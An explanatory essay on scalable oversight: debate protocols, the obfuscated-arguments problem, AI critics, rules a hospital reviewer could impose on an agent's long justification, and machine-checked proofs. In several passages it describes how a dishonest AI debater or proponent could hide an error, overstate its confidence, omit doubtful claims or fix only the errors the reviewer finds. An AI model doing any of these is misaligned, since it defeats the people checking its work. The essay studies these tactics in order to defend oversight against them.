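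*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method was meant for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly, but a debate could also help someone review finished work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about a software change. The critic, the AI that attacks the work, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender, the AI that supports the work, traces through the function to show that the value is right. The critic disputes a single step, which relies on an external code library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies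 that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version, which she can do without understanding the rest of the change.

A critic could cut the engineer's checking time from 20 hours to six minutes. Suppose the agent divides its 200 claims into two groups, the critic picks the group that contains the error, and they repeat this with the chosen group until one claim is left. That takes at most eight rounds, and the engineer checks only the last claim. In general, if every claim splits into $q$ parts and the splitting goes $d$ levels deep, the full argument has $q^d$ claims at the bottom, but a debate follows only one path down to them.

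Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could in principle settle questions far too complex for her to work through herself. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always tell which group contained the error.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In this "obfuscated arguments" problem, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of the argument's many steps are false.

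The usual example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows how to factor large non-prime numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer. Let $x$ be a 617-digit product of two secret primes of similar size, and suppose a dishonest defender claims that $x$ is prime. If $x$ were prime, no number from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ would divide it. The defender splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor.

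The critic's test shows that one of these two claims is false, but neither the critic nor the defender can tell which. To win, the critic has to pick the false claim, then the false half of that claim, and so on for about 1,024 rounds, until a single number is left and the judge can check it with one division. Choosing correctly every time would mean factoring $x$, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this being infeasible. A critic that guessed would succeed about once in $2^{1024}$ attempts.

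If the critic picks the wrong half, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the defender wins. This moves the burden of persuasion to the objector, who loses if nobody can find the flaw. The debate could leave the engineer worse off, because after seeing the critic attack a claim, she would check it, find it true and feel reassured about the other 199.

Letting the critic win by saying, "There is an error somewhere, but I can't tell you where," would also let a dishonest critic defeat a sound argument. Whether or not there is an error, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step she checks is correct.

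Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of $x$. They were more worried by their debates on physics questions, such as one about an iceberg, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. Some honest arguments already had around 30 claims when less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side on it, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

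They also give a recipe for such arguments. The debater asserts a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, then repeats the process with another claim. This works even if the debater doesn't know whether the answer is right. An agent that keeps adding plausible support for a change it believes is safe would be doing much the same thing, so over-production could create an obfuscated argument by accident.

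One earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out this way can be far too long even for an AI to produce.

### Doubting without finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, lets the critic express doubt without locating the error. The defender is called the prover and the critic the estimator.

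1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply that its earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply the opposite, it loses points.
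4. The prover picks one subclaim, ideally the one where the estimator seems most wrong, and they repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. At the bottom, a person judges one small claim, and her verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities in the scoring.

The points at stake grow with each level, so the human verdict counts most.

Suppose one of the agent's 200 claims is false, the conclusion needs all of them, and nobody knows which one is wrong. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, which makes the conclusion false, while rating each claim 99.5 percent likely to be true. The prover picks a claim and bets that 99.5 percent is too low. It gains 0.005 points if the claim is true and loses 0.995 if it is false, so on average it gains

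$$0.995 \times 0.005 - 0.005 \times 0.995 = 0.$$

The prover has to show that a particular doubt is mistaken, and in which direction. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding an error where neither side can find it. This matches the rule that the proponent loses when doubt remains.

The estimator is also penalized for groundless doubt. If it gives a plainly true claim a probability of 50 percent, the prover can pick that claim and gain half a point. In ordinary argument, a reviewer who blocks a change by asking one baseless question after another faces no such penalty.

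The theorem behind the protocol assumes that the person judges the last claim correctly and that an honest prover has the correct answer to every subclaim it uses. It also assumes that the estimator has more computing power than the prover. The factor grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so a real debate would have to split 200 claims in several small steps. Finally, training must produce an estimator that responds almost as well as possible to whatever the prover does. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, which nobody would have.

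If all this holds, the trained prover answers nearly all questions correctly. But this is an average over many questions, so it is more useful to a developer training a model than to an engineer reviewing one file.

The theorem's history shows how hard errors can be to spot. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, the condition that an argument must not depend too heavily on any one claim. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

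### Arguments that are too fragile

Stability matters because an honest prover can also lose. Suppose all 200 claims are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can still say that exactly one is false and rate each claim 99.5 percent likely to be true. The prover then gains only 0.005 points whichever claim it picks, hardly more than a dishonest prover would get.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number. When the conclusion needs all 200 claims, $\rho$ is 200. In their example of a sturdier argument, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this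 conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4. If the prover can find only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it even if the conclusion is true.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement explicit in a newer protocol. The defender loses at once if the critic shows that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. If the conclusion is wrong, each pick has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of hitting an error. In the drug example, 11 random checks would find an error about 96 percent of the time and take just over an hour, at six minutes each. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

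Li and colleagues also prove that no debate protocol can do substantially better if asking for a human judgement is the only way to learn whether a basic claim is true. By their formula, someone who wants to be right 95 percent of the time about an argument with 200 necessary claims needs at least 180 checks, or 18 hours of the engineer's time. A real critic may have other ways to learn, such as running the software or recognising a familiar bug, and could then go straight to the error. If it has none, more rounds of debate won't substantially reduce the number of checks a fragile file needs.

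The proponent therefore has to present a sturdy argument before anyone checks its claims, so this requirement resembles a burden of production. Suppose the case for infants' doses rests on three tests. If the conclusion needs all three, $\rho$ is 3, and if any two are enough, it is 1.5. But the file would have to state which applies, and ordinary prose often leaves that unclear.

Some conclusions are fragile however the proponent presents them. The change is safe only if the dose is right for every drug it affects. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check by having a second AI object to it.

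### What happened when researchers tried it

The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debate reading-comprehension questions while stronger AI models played the part of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent throughout training. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

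Guan and Hou say their result does not refute the theory, but they blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, as well as the models' size. Their experiment can't establish that the mismatch is a cause, because models that struggle to split a claim sensibly are a poor test of what happens when capable models split one. Training even the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. They also didn't include deliberately hidden flaws, so nobody has yet shown whether the protocol stops obfuscation in practice.

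Simpler debates have done better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on questions about code, logic and mathematics. The weaker models judged better with debate than with advice from a single AI, but only if they were capable enough to begin with. According to an earlier version of the paper, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rounds of rebuttal made almost no difference.

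This is encouraging for a busy reviewer, who could ask for one short objection and skip the debate. Arguments on both sides may help people too, as they seemed to help participants in the exam experiment reject wrong answers. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which reports very similar findings, leaves open whether they apply to work that no program can check.

### Objections are also text to check

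A critic can give a reviewer too much to check as easily as a proponent can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic sends the engineer 40 objections that each take six minutes to check, and that they include the decisive error 80 percent of the time when one exists. In the earlier model, one change in ten is wrong and catching an error saves her 50 hours, so checking all 40 objections would save her an average of four hours, which is as long as the checking takes. If the critic sent only its three best objections and these included the error half the time, she would save an average of 2.5 hours for 18 minutes' work.

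Her costs also depend on how well the critic judges which faults matter, a job that Anthropic's scanning service largely left to curl's maintainers.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending what they believed, but that arguing for the opposite side could lead them to write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. A critic whose job is to attack every change could therefore write an impressive case against a sound change. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the related concern that training will make models compelling faster than it makes them accurate on hard-to-verify questions.

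The reviewer can protect herself by checking the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust. She can test a specific objection, such as that the new code rounds an infant's dose up, by running that case. But if the critic objects only that the design seems risky, she has to decide how far to trust its judgement.

### How good is the critic's judgement?

AI judgement has been poor on one kind of work that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 proposal pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

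Other researchers' scores agreed with the researcher's choice of proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the worst agreed about 41 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and only Fable 5 did clearly better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50 percent may be bad luck.

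Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure of 77 percent by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, so the two scores in a comparison often came from different people. Researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, so the 77 percent describes people on unusually clear cases. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes per proposal, and thought that neither the people nor the models had enough time and information to give a considered opinion.

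Choosing the better of two proposals is also different from finding a flaw in one. These results are a good reason not to rely on an AI critic's overall verdict on a research plan, but they are less informative about a specific objection that a reviewer can check.

They also suggest that models can share a blind spot. The models were told not to focus on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, but they did anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, this focus seemed to drive 42 percent of the models' predictions. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, so the gain is about three pairs.

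A critic that shares the agent's blind spots provides less assurance when it finds nothing. Suppose one change in ten is wrong, and the engineer believes that her critic catches 80 percent of errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, she will estimate the remaining risk of an error at about 2 percent. But if half of all errors come from misunderstandings that the critic shares with the agent, it misses those and catches only 40 percent of the total, so the real risk is about 6 percent.

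Using a critic from a different developer might help, though TASTE included models from several companies and nearly all of them did badly. What the critic reads may matter more. If the agent's 60-page justification misstates how the software stores a patient's weight, a critic that starts there may accept the error and check everything else against it. The engineer could first give the critic only the code and the hospital's records, then show it the justification after it has written down its objections.

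## What can a reviewer demand before starting to read?

A second AI could help the engineer with the 60 pages, but the hospital could also refuse to accept them in that form. Rules about the form of a submission increase the burden of production. Someone can often enforce these rules without understanding the contents, as the patent office does when it sets aside a list submitted without the required fee.

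### A limit on length

Suppose the hospital gives the proponent five pages to make its case, plus annexes of any length that the engineer may ignore. If the five pages don't persuade her, she can refuse without opening the annexes. She has less to check, and her refusal is easier to defend because colleagues can't ask her what was wrong with a particular page of the annexes.

A proponent could still fill five pages with 100 short claims, so a limit on claims may matter more than a limit on pages. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) observes that if a paper makes ten loosely connected claims, reviewers can't verify any of them well. The proponent could also move a known problem into an annex, so the hospital should treat the problem as undisclosed unless it appears in the five pages.

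Splitting the work is harder to prevent. Twelve five-page submissions contain as much text as the original file, so the hospital might also have to limit the number of submissions. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, temporarily restricted how fast every author could submit while it improved its moderation (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). It had received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as in September 2024.

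Submissions to the preprint server still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They had earlier doubled in two years, growing by about 3 percent a month, so October's total is close to what that trend would have produced without a cap. One month is too little to judge the policy, and the cap may have stopped a few authors from sending far more. But a limit per author can't control the total when many authors each send a little more than before.

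### A list of decisive claims

The hospital could instead require the proponent to list the claims on which the conclusion depends and link each one to its evidence. *Preventing the Collapse* suggests that AI tools could draw up such maps for scientific papers, and that a conference could quickly check whether a paper's claims are traceable before reviewing it in full. Celik and Al-Hashimi would add to the list any checks that nobody has done yet. Otherwise, they argue, authors pass their unchecked claims on to the reviewers.

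The evidence should let the reviewer find out if a claim is false. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends starting with the claims whose failure matters and asking what could disprove each one. For example, if a change affects who may see patients' records, the evidence could be a test that tries to open a record from an account that should be refused. The reviewer can run the test and see whether it fails, which makes it much more useful than a paragraph saying that access is still secure.

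This has some experimental support. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes mattered more. Explanations helped when they made checking worth the effort. None of the experiments involved a list of decisive claims for a long software change, so they support the principle more than this particular rule.

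A proponent can defeat the purpose of the list by making its claims too broad. "All dosing functions behave correctly" is one claim, but checking it could take a week. The hospital could require each claim to be narrow enough to check in a few minutes using the linked evidence. The proponent could also list easily confirmed claims and leave out the doubtful ones, and no rule about wording can prevent that.

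### A confidence figure for every claim

If the proponent states how sure it is of each claim, the engineer can start with the least certain ones. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, July 2026) measured how much reading this could save in regulated financial firms. It tested four AI models on six tasks that such firms do every day, including extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether an account's balances add up. Each model did each task in three setups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage, state its confidence in each answer, and decline to answer when the document gave no support. In the third, it did all this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it.

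Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would read the least confident answers first and stop at some cut-off. Ahuja used half of the cases to look for a cut-off that would leave errors in no more than 1 percent of all answers, then tested whether the same cut-off kept errors within 1 percent on the other half. This test is stricter than choosing the cut-off after seeing all the errors, which a real reviewer can't do.

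| Setup | Share of output to review | Error limit held | Answers correct | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that self-verification was the only setup to fail the error test. It let reviewers skip slightly more of the output, but the answers were no more accurate, so nothing made up for the reduced reading. But 17 configurations counted as a pass and 16 as a failure, so the verdict depends on a single configuration. The more useful finding is that a second pass took almost twice as long as citations and confidence alone, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

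The fall from 100 to 49 percent may also overstate how much reading the confidence figures save. The plain setup scores 100 percent because Ahuja assumes that a reviewer without confidence figures has to read everything. But every tool extracted the fund terms perfectly, even in the plain setup, so after a successful pilot a firm could reasonably have checked only a sample of that work. The confidence figures were also rather weak. A right answer got a higher figure than a wrong one about 63 percent of the time in the second setup, and only 52 percent of the time when the tools summarised real financial filings, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

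The study is small, has one author, and used artificial documents for four of the six tasks. It also shows how agreement can mislead a checker. One answer in Ahuja's answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible.

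The obvious way to game this rule is to claim 99 percent confidence in everything. Jarmak warns that a percentage nobody has compared with actual results makes a claim more persuasive without making it more informative. One remedy is to score the proponent's past figures. Under the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, a claim stated with probability $p$ earns a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if it is true and $p^2$ if it is false. Suppose the agent is really 80 percent sure. If it says so, its expected penalty is

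$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

If the agent exaggerates and says 99 percent, its expected penalty rises to about 0.196. But the hospital can only score claims that somebody has checked, and the penalty only discourages exaggeration if the agent tries to minimize it.

The engineer should still check decisive claims even when the figures are reported honestly. If 15 decisive claims each independently have a 1 percent chance of being false, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one is false. A 1 percent error rate may be fine for routine answers, but it is too high when a single error invalidates the conclusion.

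### Someone's name on the file

The hospital could require a named person to vouch for the agent's work. Someone on the proponent's side then has something to lose, and submissions arrive only as fast as people are willing to sign them.

arXiv holds authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it. In May 2026 it clarified the penalty for failing to check AI output. Research Information quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that clear evidence of this means "we can't trust anything in the paper". The authors face a one-year ban, and afterwards a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Evidence that counts includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the AI, such as an offer to make changes. First-time contributors also need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT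 Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

A signature does not prove that anybody has read the work. In October, Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, listed 30 papers on arXiv or submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, that contained blank placeholders or statements that their results were not real. One described all the values in its tables as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace. These papers suggest that some authors put their names to work without reading it closely, though Shah points out that the statements don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead.

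The person who signs the file has the same problem as the engineer. Suppose reading it properly takes 20 hours, and signing it unread carries a 5 percent chance of a penalty. Reading it is worthwhile only if the penalty is worse than losing 400 hours of work. A year's ban may be that bad for a scientist, but a mild reprimand from a hospital manager isn't.

Detection is also difficult. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts supported arXiv's policy but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The demand for undeniable evidence protects honest authors, but a careless author can avoid the ban by deleting the AI's remarks and leaving the false results in. Asking authors to declare their use of AI hasn't solved this. Curl's form did not produce reliable disclosure, and Ma cites large-scale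 evidence that journals' policies haven't either.

Vouching works better when it requires an answer that is hard to give without looking at the work. Jarmak contrasts "Have you reviewed this?", which anyone can answer by ticking a box, with asking which access rule changed and which refused request shows that the rule still works. At the hospital, the form might require the signatory to name the test that shows the correct dose for the smallest infant the ward treats. The agent could write her answer, so the engineer might have to ask her in person, which takes a few minutes but makes the answer much harder to delegate.

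### One false claim sends it back

Under a stricter rule, the reviewer checks a few claims at random and returns the whole submission if any is false. The reviewer doesn't have to find the most serious error, because a carelessly prepared submission will usually contain others. arXiv's policy follows similar reasoning, treating one invented reference as enough to discredit the rest of the paper.

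If she checked 20 claims at random in a file with ten false claims among 200, she would return it about 66 percent of the time. The proponent now risks a delay by leaving all the checking to her. Because the selection is random, the agent also can't predict which pages she will read.

However, an agent can correct the error the reviewer found and resubmit within minutes. If it fixes only what she finds each time, it has at least a 71 percent chance of passing within three attempts, possibly with most of the false claims still in the file. The rule therefore needs a waiting period, a limit on attempts or a fee for each new review. arXiv's ban works partly because it lasts a year.

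The rule's 20 random checks would miss a single decisive error nine times out of ten. The rule would also send back 19 percent of files whose only faults are two wrong page numbers. Excusing harmless mistakes would fix that, but then the proponent could argue that each mistake was harmless, and the engineer would have to answer.

Random checks are most useful for measuring how careful a proponent usually is. The decisive claims are few enough to deserve a check every time.

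### Proofs that a program checks

Formal proofs are the strongest case. In a language such as Lean, an author states a theorem and writes a proof detailed enough for a program to check every step, so the proof's length hardly matters to the reader. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, even if no human could find the gap. The burden of persuasion is entirely on the author, because a reviewer can disregard the proof until the program accepts it.

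Until recently, this took more work than most authors could do. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. An AI's ability to produce enormous amounts of text helps the reader here, because a program checks nearly all of it.

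In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. The first two show that equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time without any outside force.

| Result | What people can read | Lean proof |
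|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (fluids without friction) | A human-readable proof | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes equations (fluids with friction) | A paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs proper writing up | Yes |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (where certain functions equal zero) | No written proof | Yes, and enormous |

A reviewer who only has to decide whether these theorems are true can treat all three alike. The differences matter to people who want to understand the proofs or use their ideas elsewhere.

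The Riemann proof shows how much a reviewer can demand before starting to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

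Torres also mentions a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis that appeared the day Alpöge's was released. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. They had to look for the faults, as the engineer does, whereas nobody had to search Alpöge's far longer proof for a gap.

A person still has to read the theorem's statement, because a program can't check whether it matches what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts that reading at about 20 lines for the Riemann proof. A later version cut the proof to about 76,000 lines without changing what a person has to read.

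Even twenty lines can contain a mistake. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis didn't exclude that point. If Lean's arbitrary value there had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real question. The value is about −0.977, so the omission caused no error, but it took two experts to notice the risk.

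That kind of mistake makes a theorem impossible to prove, so somebody would probably find it. A statement that is too easy is worse, because the program will accept its proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that AI models sometimes replace the original question with an easier one. Code can also prove less than readers assume. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might have thought so.

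Definitions can also add a lot of reading. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most intricate ones.

The checking program may have faults as well. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a brief surge of bugs that people found in Lean and similar programs in 2026 with the help of AI. Mathematicians respond by running several independent checkers. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to.

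Most decisions can't take this form because nobody can state precisely what would make them right. The agent might prove that the new code gives the dose in the hospital's table for every weight from 0.5 to 200 kilograms. That proof would replace many of the 200 claims, but it wouldn't show that the table is right or that every ward enters weights in kilograms. A definition of "safe" that covered the wards, the staff and the patients might be longer than the original justification, and the engineer would have to check the definition instead.

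### Fifteen claims in an hour and a half

Suppose the hospital asks for a list of decisive claims, and the agent names 15 of its 200. At six minutes each, the engineer can check all 15 in an hour and a half and have half an hour left. In the cost model, checking them is worth her time if, when there is a decisive error, the list includes it at least 30 percent of the time.

If all 15 claims turn out to be true, how much she learns depends on how likely the list was to include an error if the change had one, just as a critic's report of no errors is more reassuring when the critic is good at finding them. If the list would include the error only 30 percent of the time, the risk that the change is wrong falls only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

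By choosing those 15 claims, the agent also claims that none of the other 185 is decisive. The reviewer can use her last half hour to test that. Judging whether a claim matters is quicker than finding out whether it is true, so suppose it takes her a minute. She picks 30 of the 185 at random and asks of each, "If this were false, would the change still be safe?" If the agent left out five decisive claims, she has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one. The rule that one failure sends everything back makes sense here, because one missing claim is a reason to distrust the whole selection. But if the agent left out only one, her chance of finding it is 16 percent.

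A reviewer can use a second list to estimate how many decisive claims are missing from the agent's. Suppose another AI, given only the code and the hospital's records, names 12 decisive claims, nine of which are also on the agent's list. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. The second AI found nine of the agent's 15 claims, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all decisive claims, there are about $12/0.6 = 20$. The two lists together contain 18, so about two are probably missing from both. But this assumes that the lists are independent. If the two AIs tend to miss the same claims, their lists will agree closely and look more complete than they are.

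The engineer could also write down what worries her before she sees the agent's list. Jarmak describes a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Steps that forced participants to think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong AI answers but didn't eliminate it, and the most effective steps were the least popular. An engineer who has to do this for every minor change may start copying last week's answers.

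For dosing software, the hospital could keep a standing list of questions about infants, missing weights, units, rounding and maximum doses, and add to it after every incident. The proponent would have to answer all of them, whether or not it thought they mattered. This would keep it from leaving out a known danger, but the list might not cover a new kind of failure.

The Riemann proof doesn't have this weakness. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland's log shows that Alpöge's theorems use only the three standard ones. So a reader who has checked the statement and its definitions knows that the 17 million lines add no further assumptions. The engineer can't use a program to rule out hidden assumptions in the other 185 claims, or to find an assumption that the agent never wrote down.

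## Who should win when the reviewer is still in doubt?

The engineer won't be certain the change is safe even after checking every decisive claim on the agent's list. She still has to approve or refuse it, and how sure she needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let $P$ be the chance that the work is sound, $A$ the loss from approving unsound work and $R$ the loss from refusing sound work. Approving has an expected loss of $(1-P)A$, and refusing has an expected loss of $PR$. So she should approve only if $(1-P)A < PR$, which means

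$$P > \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 90 percent. Some legal scholars derive standards of proof the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gets 90 percent for a criminal trial by assuming that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If both mistakes are equally bad, as in many civil cases, the threshold is 50 percent. A 50 percent threshold also produces the fewest mistakes overall, so a hospital that insists on 90 percent accepts more mistakes in exchange for fewer serious ones.

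The size of $R$ depends on what happens after a refusal. If the proponent can return next week with the missing test, refusing sound work only delays it by a week. If the change repairs a fault that is already giving patients wrong doses, $R$ may be as large as $A$, in which case a better than even chance that the change is sound is enough to accept it.

### What unread pages are worth

Suppose that 80 percent of changes like this one turn out to be sound, rather than the 90 percent in the cost model. The engineer receives the 60 pages but has no time to open them. The unread file is evidence that the change is sound only to the extent that a sound change was more likely than an unsound one to come with such a file. An agent that documents everything will write 60 pages in both cases, so the probability that the change is sound stays at 80 percent. That is below the threshold, so she should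 refuse.

To go from 80 to 90 percent confidence that the change is sound, she needs evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if the change is sound as if it is unsound, because the odds have to rise from 4:1 to 9:1. Length alone is unlikely to be that informative. Even if the agent produced a file this long for 95 percent of sound changes and only 80 percent of unsound ones, the chance that the change is sound would rise only to 83 percent. It could also fall if the agent writes more when it has trouble with a task.

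Suppose she checks the decisive claims and they all pass. If this check exposes unsound work 90 percent of the time and never fails sound work, a clean result is ten times as likely when the change is sound as when it is unsound. The odds that the change is sound rise from 4:1 to 40:1, or about 98 percent, and she should approve it. The check would need to expose at least 56 percent of unsound changes to justify approval. The random two-hour check in the cost model exposes far fewer, so a clean result from it would raise the probability to only 82 percent.

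The threshold for approval can also be too high for a good check to meet. If a wrong approval were 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the reviewer would need to be 99 percent sure that approving was right, and a check that left her 98 percent sure would not be enough.

### Which way a shortage of time pushes

The first rule that follows is that "not shown in the time allowed" should be a sufficient reason to refuse. Similarly, under the U.S. Code (2020), the government must refuse to approve a new drug if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". It must also refuse if the test results do not show that the drug is safe, so officials don't have to find a danger first. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, officials had turned down an application on this basis because they found the company's tests inadequate and badly designed. Applicants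 still get notice, a chance for a hearing and a right to appeal.

US patent law makes the opposite presumption, that an application meets the requirements. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it in the time available is expected to allow it. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more.

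Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, and the most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at a senior grade had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at a junior grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

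A promotion may change other things besides an examiner's hours, such as her independence, so time might not explain the whole effect. But the extra grants don't seem to be good patents that junior examiners had missed. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, says examiners short of time are more likely to allow an invalid patent than to reject a valid one, a conclusion based partly on later legal challenges. It also reports an estimate that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs.

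When patent examiners run out of time, the applicant benefits because the law favours the applicant. If the hospital makes "not shown" a sufficient reason to refuse, a shortage of time should lead to more refusals. Nobody has tested this by giving the same reviewers both rules, but it follows from what an undecided reviewer is supposed to do under each rule.

### Asking, approving and refusing

A second rule is that the proponent must answer a reviewer's question even if she hasn't offered a counter-proof. Theorists dispute whether this holds for every critical question, but it is reasonable when the proponent has the records. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains what a court can then infer from silence. Suppose a defendant could easily show the court a reliable video that would clear him if his account is true, and he knows he will lose without it. If he doesn't show it, the court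 can infer that the video is against him. Similarly, if the engineer asks for a test on the smallest infants and the proponent, who could run it in minutes, sends four pages of reassurance instead, the engineer has some reason to think the test would fail.

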